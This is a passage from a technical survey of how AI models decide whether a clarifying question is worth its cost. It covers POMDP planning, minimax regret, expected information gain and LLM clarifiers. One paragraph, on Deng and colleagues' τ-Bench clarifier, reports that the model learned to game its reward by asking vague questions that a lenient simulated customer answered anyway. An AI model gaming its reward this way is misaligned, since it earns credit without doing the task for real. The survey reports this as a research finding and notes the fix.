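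These functions only cover single boxes. For a mixture, Boutilier averages the values of its boxes by weight. This is exact for final decisions, because expected utility is linear, but despite the proof he offers, it isn't exact for questions in general, because the assistant has to choose its next step for the mixture as a whole. In the flight example, suppose a question lowers utility by 0.05 and tells the assistant nothing. An assistant that already knew the user was price-minded could ask it, book flight A and end up with 0.95. One that knew the user was time-minded could do the same with flight B. The average is therefore 0.95, but an assistant that doesn't know the user's type gets only 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.63. Averaging overrates questions, including useless ones, because it calculates their value as if the assistant will know the user's type by the time it decides.

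### What the experiments measured

Boutilier tried the method on four problems, using a 933 MHz desktop computer.

| Problem | Cost per question | Main training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 outcomes, 6 decisions | 0.08 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 outcomes, 7 decisions (the resorts) | 0.02 | about 7.7 hours |
| 20 outcomes, 30 decisions | not stated | about 38 hours |
| Bidding for 4 goods: 16 outcomes, 81 decisions | 0.01 | not stated |

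All this computation happens offline. Afterwards the program needs only a few hundredths of a second to choose its next action.

The main result is the *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the value equation when the program's estimates replace V. It was about 0.025 in the two smaller problems. A low error means the estimates are roughly consistent with one another. It doesn't measure how good the final decisions were or how many questions users had to answer. Boutilier left a systematic count of questions, with a comparison to the greedy strategy, to a longer version of the paper.

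He also reported that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In several runs of the seven-outcome problem, it kept asking about one outcome after it had enough information to make the best decision. Boutilier blamed the loose approximations. The averaging over boxes probably contributed, since it overvalues questions like these. To keep the conversation moving, the program skipped any question whose answer it could predict with enough confidence. The paper makes a much better case for planning ahead than for its particular planning method.

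### Solvers that exploit structure

White and Holloway (2003) modelled question sequences in a similar way but kept the value function finite. They assumed that the assistant knows how every option scores on every attribute and is unsure only about how the user weighs the attributes.

*The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) replaces continuous utilities with a hidden state that is one of a finite number of goals, such as playing a CD or turning on the television. It also assumes that the goals are interchangeable, so all mistakes are equally bad and all goals equally easy to recognise. In its simulations, carrying out the right goal earns 100, carrying out a wrong one loses 200, and asking a general question such as "How can I help you?" loses 2. An assistant that is 60% sure of a goal would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 from acting on it, so it should ask, whichever goal it is.

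Their solver uses this symmetry by sorting the goals in each belief from most to least likely. It finds the best type of action for the sorted belief and then applies that type of action to the actual goals. With 5 to 50 goals, it ran orders of magnitude faster than a standard solver and earned about the same reward. When Doshi and Roy limited both solvers to 100 beliefs, the standard solver's policies got worse as the number of goals grew, while their solver's policies stayed close to optimal. The assistant misheard the answers to general questions half the time, so it usually had to ask several questions before it could act.

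A real booking involves several unknowns. Ten preferences with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. *Structured Parameter Elicitation* (Ko, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) avoids listing them all by storing the belief as a set of small linked tables, each covering one preference or a few that depend on each other. The belief keeps this form as long as each answer concerns preferences in the same table. Combined with sorting, the method found a reasonable policy for a problem with about 10 million combinations in roughly two minutes. SARSOP, one of the fastest general-purpose solvers at the time, couldn't load that problem. On a problem with 1,024 combinations, the method took 66 seconds to reach about the same reward that SARSOP reached in 2,275 seconds.

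This speed depends on simplifying assumptions. In the booking problems of Ko and colleagues, the assistant gets the large reward only if every preference is right, so a wrong seat is as bad as a wrong city. The assistant therefore loses the main advantage of working with expected utility, which was that it could ignore preferences that hardly matter to the decision. Assuming that goals are interchangeable also rules out the flight example, where the user loses 0.8 if the assistant wrongly books A and 0.6 if it wrongly books B. Doshi and Roy acknowledge that their symmetry is a simplification, and argue that the best policy is often fairly robust to small errors in the model.

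An assistant can also search ahead from only its current belief, without computing a policy for all beliefs. *Preference Construction* (2025) does this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible continuations of the conversation and concentrates on the promising ones. The number of continuations grows very fast. With 100 yes/no questions to choose from, there are 200 question-and-answer combinations one step ahead, 40,000 two steps ahead and 8 million three steps ahead.

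In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024) compared Monte Carlo tree search with an exhaustive search that checks every question. Their assistant could ask up to ten questions, such as "Do you like science fiction movies?", before recommending a film or an album. It used neural networks to predict the user's next answer and how much the user would like the recommendation, rather than updating an explicit belief. The users were simulated from real ratings and had a 10% chance of leaving at each step. The exhaustive search generally led to better recommendations, even though it could look only one step ahead on two of the three datasets because anything deeper took too long. It could look further ahead on the smallest dataset, which had 18 film genres. For large sets of questions, checking every question one step ahead can lead to better recommendations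 than sampling a few long conversations.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Without discounting, a one-step assistant and a planner with the same belief can disagree about whether to ask only if no single question has an EVOI above its cost, but the expected regret of the best immediate decision is larger than the lowest cost of any question. If some question's EVOI exceeds its cost, the planner will ask something too, though perhaps a different question, because the option of asking again can't make an answer worth less. If the expected regret is smaller than the lowest cost, both will act at once, because no sequence of questions can gain more than that regret. In the resort example, the EVOI is 0, the cost is 0.02 and the expected regret is 0.20, so the assistant has good reason to look further ahead.

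This condition can also arise in the flight example when answers are right 90% of the time. Once the user has said "price", the one-step rule stops because one more answer can't change the booking, even though the expected regret is still 0.055. But two "travel time" answers in a row would change it, so the assistant could ask again, and then once more only if the answer is "travel time". If the errors are independent, this plan improves expected utility by about 0.039 before the cost of asking, and takes 1.16 questions on average. At 0.05 per question, the plan costs 0.058, so the planner stops too. At 0.03, it costs 0.035, so the planner keeps asking while the one-step assistant books the flight.

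Much also depends on which questions the assistant can ask. If it could show the user all six resort packages and ask for their favourite, that one question would have an EVOI of 0.20, and even a myopic assistant would ask it. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) show that a plan of n questions with k possible answers each can't be worth more than the best single question with kⁿ answers, because the plan can end in at most kⁿ ways. They also prove that no question with kⁿ answers is worth more than asking the user to choose from the best shortlist of kⁿ options, as long as the user always picks the best option on the list. The assistant can split this choice into short questions by repeatedly asking which group contains the user's favourite, for example packages 1 to 3 or packages 4 to 6.

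Group questions are necessary here. If the user might rank four options in any order, two comparisons between single options can eliminate only two of them, whereas two group questions always find the favourite. The greedy method for building shortlists also works for these plans. It still guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value, but only if the assistant builds the whole plan in advance rather than picking questions one at a time without looking ahead. The shortlist also doubles with each yes/no question, reaching 1,024 options for ten questions. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle with group questions unless the groups are familiar categories. A user could answer "Nonstop or with a stop?" but would struggle to choose between two arbitrary lists drawn from 40 flights. Cohn and colleagues also fix the number of questions beforehand and apply no penalty for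 asking them, so their method plans the sequence but doesn't determine when the assistant should stop.

One-step selection is not generally guaranteed to come close to the best plan. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) cites proofs from a related search problem that looking one step ahead can be arbitrarily worse than looking two or more steps ahead, and that the best long-range plan is hard even to approximate. It still uses a one-step method. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) mentions the POMDP formulation but also uses a one-step method, myopic EVOI, because it is simpler and commonly used. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) formulates the choice of several questions as a joint optimisation problem, but in most of its experiments it fixes the questions one at a time to save computation.

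*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that this shortcut loses little in its setting, where the assistant asks a new user five questions about 15 criteria. The assistant's model of the user already captures how the criteria are correlated, so an answer about one criterion is also evidence about others. The paper reports that five ways of choosing questions differed in their results by at most 0.04. But all five look only one step ahead, so the comparison can't show how much a planner would have gained. Knowing the correlations doesn't guarantee a small loss either, since in the resort example the assistant knows them exactly and one-step EVOI is still zero.

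Planning is even harder for recent assistants because questions and answers can be any sentence. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes clarification as a POMDP but solves it by reinforcement learning. The language model learns when to ask and when to answer from rewarded practice conversations, without keeping an explicit belief about the user's intent. *MIGU* (2026), a system for robots that must work out which object an instruction refers to, rules out longer dialogues so that it can respond in real time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable and say that existing solvers can't handle conversations in natural language, so REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. It scores possible actions against every candidate intent, and could use those scores to estimate the expected regret of acting now. It could then search further ahead only when that regret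 is well above the cost of a question and no single question seems worth asking.

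## Asking to limit the worst-case loss, without probabilities

All the methods described so far start from a belief about the user. That belief can be badly wrong, as it was when the assistant that learned its prior from business travellers began to serve students. *Minimax regret* is a way to choose decisions and questions using only the set of utility functions the user might have, without assigning them probabilities.

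*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives two reasons for limiting the worst-case loss. The first is that reasonable priors for a wide range of users are hard to develop, whereas upper and lower limits on utilities are easier to obtain and to compute with. The second is that a worst-case limit protects each individual user, whereas a recommendation that is good on average can still be bad for a particular user. Some procurement clients had complained about this risk. They didn't want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low, and wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions.

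### The flight example without probabilities

The assistant keeps a *feasible set* C, which contains every utility function consistent with the answers so far. The *pairwise regret* of decision d against decision d′ is the most that the user could lose by getting d instead of d′:

PR(d, d′, C) = max_{u in C} [EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

The *maximum regret* of d is its largest pairwise regret against any available decision. *Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any decision achieves:

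MR(d, C) = max_{d′} PR(d, d′, C)

MMR(C) = min_d MR(d, C)

In the flight example, C contains the price-minded and the time-minded utility functions. The maximum regret is 0.8 for flight A, if the user is time-minded, and 0.6 for flight B, if the user is price-minded. The assistant therefore books B, which limits the loss to 0.6. Under the expected-utility rule, it booked A because the user was more likely to be price-minded, but minimax regret doesn't use probabilities.

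If the assistant asks about price and time and the user always answers correctly, only one utility function remains and the regret falls to zero. Usually the feasible set shrinks more gradually. Suppose the assistant knows only that A is worth between 0.2 and 1 to the user and B between 0.4 and 1, in any combination. It uses a standard gamble to ask whether A is worth at least 0.6.

| | Range for A | Range for B | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Booking |
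|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.2–1 | 0.4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |
| After "yes" | 0.6–1 | 0.4–1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| After "no" | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |

The guarantee improves from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.2. An answer can never make it worse, because removing utility functions from C can't increase any decision's maximum regret. Expected loss can rise after an answer, as it did when a student told the business-travel assistant "price" and the expected loss of its booking went from 0.03 to 0.19.

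### Choosing questions that improve the guarantee

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares three myopic methods for choosing the next standard-gamble question. The most cautious method picks the question whose less helpful answer would still lower minimax regret the most.

This method easily gets stuck. Suppose there are three flights, A, B and C, and each could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Whichever flight the assistant books might be worth 0 while another is worth 1, so minimax regret is 1. If the assistant asks whether A is worth at least 0.5 and the user says no, either B or C could still be worth 0 while the other is worth 1, so minimax regret stays at 1. Every other question about a single flight has the same problem, so the assistant finds nothing worth asking.

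The second method averages the improvements from the two answers, but it can also get stuck. A "yes" to "Is A worth at least l?" lowers minimax regret by l and a "no" doesn't lower it, so the average improvement is l/2, which is highest at l = 1. The assistant therefore asks whether A is as good as the best possible outcome. If the answer is "no", it learns nothing and asks the same question again.

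The third method, *maximum expected improvement*, weights each answer by its probability. If all values of A are equally likely, the expected improvement is l(1 − l), which is highest at l = 0.5. Wang and Boutilier proved that this method always finds a useful question as long as minimax regret is above zero. It reintroduces a prior, but only to choose questions, so a poor prior can lead to extra questions without weakening the guarantee.

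The experiment used a simulated bidder for three goods, with 27 possible decisions and 40 randomly drawn utility functions. The most cautious method got stuck after at most five questions in every run, when the average guaranteed limit on regret was still 0.8. With maximum expected improvement, the average limit fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and reached about 0.04 within 40. The actual regret was already below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero by 20, so most later questions helped prove that the decision was good but did little to improve it.

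### Products with billions of configurations

Boutilier and colleagues applied minimax regret to problems with too many options to list. Their car-rental problem has about 62 billion possible configurations, and their house-buying problem has about 48 million. They write the utility of a house as a sum of terms that each depend on up to three features, since a large yard may matter less if there is a park nearby. The house model then needs only 160 numbers, or *parameters*, and the assistant keeps an upper and a lower limit for each.

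To compute minimax regret, their program first finds the best option against a short list of competitors. It then searches for the competitor, and the feasible utility function, that would make the user regret this option most. It adds that competitor to the list and repeats until it can't find one that would cause more regret. The car-rental problem needed only 63 competitors and took 15 seconds.

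The simplest way to choose questions is to *halve the largest gap*. The assistant finds the parameter with the widest range and asks whether its value is above the midpoint. Minimax regret can't exceed the sum of the widest gaps in the different parts of the utility function. With n parameters, n questions are enough to halve that sum, so the assistant can calculate in advance a number of questions that is sure to be enough. For the house model, reducing the sum to an eighth could take as many as 480 questions.

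Under the *current-solution* strategy, the assistant considers only the option it would recommend now and that option's strongest competitor. It asks about the parameter with the widest range among those that affect either option. If the answer raises the lower limit for the current recommendation or lowers the upper limit for its competitor, the pairwise regret between them falls. Other answers may leave minimax regret unchanged, so there is no comparable limit, known in advance, on the number of questions.

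It nevertheless worked much better in simulations with 45 users per problem, all of whom answered correctly. In the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at 18% of the best option's utility, fell below 2% after 80 questions and was almost zero after 160. In the house problem, it fell from 40% to below 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap did poorly on car rentals because it asked about combinations of features that no available car has.

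The current-solution strategy took 83 seconds to choose each car-rental question, but limiting it to five seconds made almost no difference to the results. Another strategy, which asks about the options with the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit, worked almost as well and took 0.1 seconds.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary consumer choices, but consider that number reasonable when the stakes are high. The algorithm for prenatal testing needed far fewer questions, but it used a prior and limited only the expected loss, not the worst-case loss.

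### Plans with several decisions

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the approach to sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. The assistant knows how actions change the state but has only upper and lower limits on the rewards. It chooses a whole policy, whose regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Under the current-solution strategy, the assistant multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or its strongest competitor, would collect that reward, then asks about the reward with the highest product.

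On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this strategy needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. At the end, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because much of the information gained did not affect the choice of policy.

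Their second problem was to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed, and it had 900 combinations of state and action. Minimax regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. Regan and Boutilier also tried the *maximin* rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Its questions covered 68% of the combinations and reduced regret more slowly. Regret counts only the losses that a different policy would have avoided, whereas maximin gives great weight to cases in which every policy earns little, even if the choice of policy hardly matters in those cases.

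Users find it hard to compare complete plans, so Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, ask them standard-gamble questions about single outcomes while working backwards through a decision tree. If the user accepts a total regret of 0.1 and no path through the tree has more than five decisions, the assistant keeps asking questions at each decision until the regret there is at most 0.02.

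### When an unlikely user determines the choice

Minimax regret gives a utility function the same influence whether it is common or very rare. If 99% of users are price-minded, the assistant still books flight B to avoid the regret of 0.8 that flight A would cause for the other 1%. It does so even though B's expected loss is 0.594 and A's is only 0.008.

The choice between two flights can also depend on a third that the assistant doesn't book. If a third user, who values comfort, rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.15, the maximum regrets are still 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the assistant books B. Then a first-class flight C becomes available, worth 1 to the third user and 0 to the other two. B's maximum regret rises to 0.85, A's stays at 0.8 and C's is 1, so the assistant switches to A. This sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives is a standard criticism of the criterion, which the statistician L.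 J. Savage introduced but could not defend categorically.

Boutilier and colleagues reply that worries about excessive caution are mostly unfounded if the assistant can ask questions. Maximum regret is an upper limit on expected loss under any prior over the feasible set. Once questions have reduced it to 0.02, the recommendation is within 0.02 of the best one on average, whatever the true probabilities are. This reply is good for a long interview but much weaker if the user leaves after one question, because the assistant must then decide while the unlikely utility functions are still in the set.

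### When an answer is wrong

Like the algorithm for prenatal testing, this approach discards the true utility function after one wrong answer. If a user who cares most about time says "price" by mistake, the assistant books flight A and reports a maximum regret of zero, although the actual regret is 0.8. The assistant may never discover the mistake because its questions about upper and lower limits always fall inside the current range, where no answer can contradict an earlier one.

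*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with simulated users who chose the wrong option in 10% of comparisons. The assistant had to learn how the user weighed the three to six criteria on which 1,000 options were scored.

| Method | Average number of questions | Best option found | Seconds per question |
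|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy | 4.6–16.7 | 28–60% | 3.4–4.1 |
| Bayesian | 12.1–35.9 | 97–100% | 2.6–5.5 |
| Fewest mistakes | 10.7–35.9 | 97–100% | 0.04 |

A user with this error rate answers five questions without a mistake 59% of the time and 17 questions only 17% of the time, so the low success rates of minimax regret are not surprising. These rates may exaggerate the harm from mistakes, since the test counts even a nearly optimal recommendation as a failure.

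Escamocher and colleagues propose the "fewest mistakes" method, which draws 4,000 sets of weights at random and counts how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. It keeps the sets within two contradictions of the lowest count, and stops asking when they all favour the same option. It needs neither a prior nor an error rate, but it gives no limit on the user's loss. In a test with four criteria and 10,000 sets of weights, its success rate fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

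Another remedy keeps the guarantee by allowing for a limited number of wrong answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that lets the program treat a few past answers as reversed. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) suggests setting a maximum fraction of wrong answers. In the flight example, if the assistant allows for one mistake, a single answer of "price" leaves both utility functions feasible and minimax regret at 0.6. A second "price" rules out the time-minded user, who would have had to make two mistakes. The assistant needs two or three questions instead of one to reach the guarantee, which fails if the user makes more mistakes than the assistant allowed for.

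Even when the user answers accurately, an assistant with the wrong model of how people choose can rule out the user's real preferences. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives an example in which the user follows cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. An assistant that interprets this user's answers as expected-utility choices ends up with a feasible set that doesn't contain the user's real preferences.

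### Whether the next question is worth its cost

The usual stopping rule is to ask until minimax regret falls below a chosen threshold. Boutilier and colleagues mention in a footnote that the assistant could instead stop when the cost of further interaction outweighs the improvement, and Wang and Boutilier also suggest weighing the two. However, an answer can lower minimax regret without improving the decision. In the example with ranges, a "no" lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2, but the assistant books flight B either way. A procurement client might consider the stronger guarantee worth the extra question, but a traveller who only wants the right flight gains nothing from the answer.

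The difference matters most when nearly all users are alike. Suppose 99% are price-minded and a question costs 0.05. An assistant that knows this will book A without asking, because even a perfect answer is worth only 0.008. An assistant that uses minimax regret will ask everyone, because asking can reduce the maximum regret from 0.6 to 0. For every 100 users, its questions cost 5 in total and save one person 0.8 compared with booking A for everyone.

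The assistant can safely stop asking once minimax regret is lower than the lowest cost of any question. The same rule applies to expected regret, but with minimax regret, stopping is right for every user in the feasible set, not just on average. When minimax regret is higher, the assistant needs some estimate of how likely the different answers are before it can tell whether the next question is worth its cost. The guarantee also covers only the current options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another.

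## Asking to reduce uncertainty

Minimax regret uses utilities but not probabilities. In another family of methods, the assistant keeps a probabilistic belief about what the user wants and asks the question it expects to teach it the most about the user, without calculating the utility of any decision.

### Measuring information in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. For a belief P over the possible intents θ,

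H(P) = −Σ_θ P(θ) · log₂ P(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits and is zero when one intent is certain. If N intents are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, the formula that *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses to score language models in guessing games. Eight equally likely intents have an entropy of 3 bits, and a yes/no question that splits them into two groups of four removes 1 bit. A hundred equally likely intents have about 6.6 bits, so no strategy can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than seven yes/no questions.

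The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question is the expected fall in entropy once the answer is known:

EIG(q) = H(P) − Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · H(P_r)

In the flight example, the assistant's initial 60/40 belief has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If it asks about price and travel time, and answers are right 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.36 bits after the answer "price" and to 0.59 bits after "travel time". The weighted average is 0.46, so the EIG is about 0.51 bits. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) also divides the EIG by the current entropy, because later questions have less uncertainty left to remove. By that measure, the question removes 53% of the uncertainty on average.

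The EIG is never negative, but a particular answer can leave the assistant less certain. When a student answered "price" to the business-travel assistant, the entropy of its belief rose from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. The answer still helped, because the assistant had been confident in a wrong belief.

### The case for leaving utilities out

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied the measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the design of experiments. Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) used similar measures to choose which data a learning system should collect next. MacKay pointed out that in Lindley's approach, the choice of experiment doesn't depend on any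 later decision or the losses attached to it.

This independence has large practical advantages for an assistant. EIG doesn't require utilities, which are hard to elicit, as the work on prenatal testing showed. It doesn't require a list of possible decisions either, which helps when the user wants a wedding speech, because nobody could list all the speeches the assistant might write. The assistant can also rank its questions without deciding how much utility a minute of the user's time is worth.

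EIG usually takes less computation as well. To compare questions by EVOI, the assistant must find the best decision after every possible answer to each question. In the car-rental problem, that would mean searching 62 billion configurations each time. Computing EIG requires only the updated beliefs. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses EIG to turn ambiguous requests into database queries. The system lists the unclear points in the request and asks first about the one that would most reduce the entropy over possible queries.

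### When more information is worth less

Suppose the user may be a member of a loyalty scheme that neither airline belongs to. The assistant considers membership 50% likely, whatever the user thinks about price and time, and the user will answer correctly if asked. The table compares asking about membership with asking about price and time, a question the assistant could also repeat.

| Question | EIG in bits | EVOI |
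|---|---|---|
| Price or travel time? | 0.51 | 0.252 |
| Are you in the loyalty scheme? | 1 | 0 |
| Price or travel time, again, after "price" | 0.15 | 0 |
| Price or travel time, again, after "travel time" | 0.28 | 0.009 |

When making a booking, an assistant that maximises expected information gain (EIG) might ask about a loyalty scheme first, even though the answer can't affect the booking. The assistant can safely discard questions with zero EIG, because an answer that carries no information about anything affecting the user's utilities can't improve the decision, but it can't rely on EIG to rank the remaining questions.

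A defender would reply that the assistant is measuring uncertainty about the wrong thing. MacKay derived three different criteria from three choices of what to gain information about, and an assistant could choose to measure only its uncertainty about which flight is best. The loyalty question would then yield 0 bits. Some recent systems do something similar. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It repeats this after a simulated reply to each candidate question and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) rewards an assistant, such as one for shopping or films, for reducing the uncertainty relevant to its recommendation.

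This solves the loyalty problem but still doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, and the wrong seat lowers utility by 0.02. The seat is part of the booking, so a reliable answer provides a full bit of information about which booking is best, but it raises expected utility by only 0.01. The assistant would still ask about the seat before price and time.

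EIG does not reflect such differences because it corresponds to one particular utility function, a logarithmic score. Suppose the assistant only had to state a probability for each type of user, and its score were the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true type. Its expected score would be −0.97 before the question about price and time and −0.46 afterwards, an increase of 0.51, which is exactly the EIG. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) identifies EIG as the special case of a general method in which the loss is logarithmic, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive the same equivalence for clarifying questions when the cost of asking is zero. Any change in belief affects the logarithmic score, whereas in the flight example a change matters only if it moves the probability of a price-minded user across 4/7.

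Huang and colleagues also weaken the argument that EIG takes less computation. For a broad class of losses, they replace the search for the best decision after each answer with an exact formula. The best decision in this class is a kind of average, possibly weighted toward some outcomes. This works for predicting a price or a dose, but not for choosing between flights, which can't be averaged. EIG therefore keeps much of its computational advantage for choices between separate options.

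### Deciding when to stop

EIG is never negative, so the assistant can't use it by itself to decide when to stop asking. Similarly, in the theory of experiments, Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that researchers usually choose the experiment with the most information, "setting aside experimental costs". In practice, designers add one of two stopping rules. With a *fixed budget*, the assistant asks every user the same number of questions. With a *confidence threshold*, it stops once its best guess is probable enough or the entropy is low enough.

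A fixed cap on questions is easy to explain and limits the burden on the user, but it doesn't account for how much each user has already revealed. In the prenatal study, some patients needed two questions and others 16.

Confidence thresholds adapt to the user but not to the stakes. When a perfectly reliable question costs 0.05, the assistant should book flight A without asking once it is 93.75% sure that the user is price-minded. If the trip matters ten times as much, the assistant should be about 99.4% sure before booking without asking. If the trip matters a tenth as much, the assistant should never ask.

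A single threshold of 95% therefore makes the assistant ask too often when the stakes are low and not often enough when they are high. On the minor trip, an assistant that is 60% sure asks a question that isn't worth its cost. On the major trip, one that is 96% sure doesn't ask, leaving an expected loss of 0.32 that a question would have removed at a cost of 0.05.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Value of Information* that the best threshold also depends on the cost of asking. They combined two guessing games, in which a language model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 90% threshold was the best of the simple rules when each question cost 0.01 or 0.02. At a cost of 0.05, a budget of five questions and a 50% threshold did almost equally well. At 0.10 the 50% threshold was best,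 and at 0.20 asking nothing was best.

The thresholds in that experiment applied to the model's self-reported confidence. Dong and colleagues found these reports reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, so a reported confidence of 90% could correspond to different accuracy in the two games. They acknowledge that a well-chosen threshold can perform about as well as an EVOI calculation. But a designer who sets a separate threshold for each task has to consider the stakes and the cost of asking, which EIG was supposed to make unnecessary.

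The same difficulty arises if the assistant subtracts a question's cost from its EIG, because EIG is measured in bits and cost in units of utility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such a system to compare with their own. They divided the entropy by its maximum, so that resolving complete uncertainty was always worth 1 on the cost scale. Under that conversion, the question about price and time is worth 0.51 on both the major and the minor trip.

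### Training a language model with an information reward

When goals and answers can be any sentence, an assistant can't compute EIG exactly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model, the *clarifier*, to ask informative questions. They added it to an environment built on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles retail and airline requests by calling software tools. Another language model plays the customer, and is given the full goal but opens with a vague request. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks one question or lets the agent continue.

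During training, the clarifier's reward depended on how far the customer's answer moved its belief towards the true goal:

R = (1/L) · [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, A is its answer, and G* is a written statement of the true goal, L tokens long. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.) The reward is the average increase in the log-probability the model gives to each token of G*. If the clarifier doesn't ask, the belief stays the same, so the reward is zero.

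In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the new shoes, which they had already specified, earned a reward of −0.05. Asking about the payment method led the customer to give the gift card number and earned 0.65. The possibility of a negative reward created some incentive not to ask, even without an explicit penalty for taking the customer's time.

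The original simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal even in response to a vague question such as "Is there anything else?" The clarifier soon learned to exploit this to earn reward, and asked little else. Deng and colleagues therefore trained it with a stricter customer that answered only specific questions, then tested it with the original one.

The clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations and tested with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The reported average success rate rose from 23.6% without clarification to 27.3% with it, while the average number of steps rose from 24.6 to 24.9. However, the five agents' results in the same table average 27.0%, which makes the gain 3.4 percentage points rather than 3.7. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 in retail. This is encouraging because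 the clarifier's training included no airline tasks, but 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three extra successes in 50 tasks.

Clarification raised success from 15.4% to 17.8% with the agent used in training. Giving that agent the customer's full intent at the start produced 18.0%, so clarification achieved nearly all the improvement that better information could offer, and most failures had causes other than missing information. A clarifier trained on another language model's ratings of its questions did equally well in retail but reduced airline success from 14.3% without clarification to 8%. These comparisons favour training on information gain over training on ratings. They don't include a clarifier rewarded for completing the task, so they can't show that information gain is a better objective than utility.

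As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. Free answers can't reduce an ideal decision-maker's expected utility, but extra dialogue can distract a language model from relevant details.

The experiment provides little evidence about how much questions burden users. A question and its answer count as steps, just as a tool call does, although only the question interrupts someone. The agents asked an average of 1.2 questions per task, but the step count rose by only 0.3 because they took fewer steps elsewhere. The customers were simulated, and nobody measured their effort or patience. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent or a separate controller still has to judge whether the expected information justifies the burden on the user.

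## Language-model assistants that weigh questions against their cost

Unlike the clarifier trained by Deng and colleagues, other recent systems compute what an answer is worth to the user, using numbers from a language model. Chajewska and colleagues learned a prior from 51 completed interviews and asked questions in a fixed form. Nobody has such data for a request like "buy a t-shirt", but a language model can suggest what the user might mean, what to ask, and how each kind of user would reply.

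### The calculation as a series of prompts

Dong and colleagues turn the one-step rule into a loop:

1. The model states a probability for each possible intent, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. In the guessing games it proposes five.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
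4. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn, and the model states its probabilities again.
5. The program computes the EVOI of each question from these numbers and subtracts a fixed cost per question.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the assistant asks it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it acts.

In step 4, the model states its new belief directly. The earlier methods computed it with Bayes' rule, which ties the new belief to the old one and to the response model. Without that rule, the new probabilities need not agree with the predictions in step 3.

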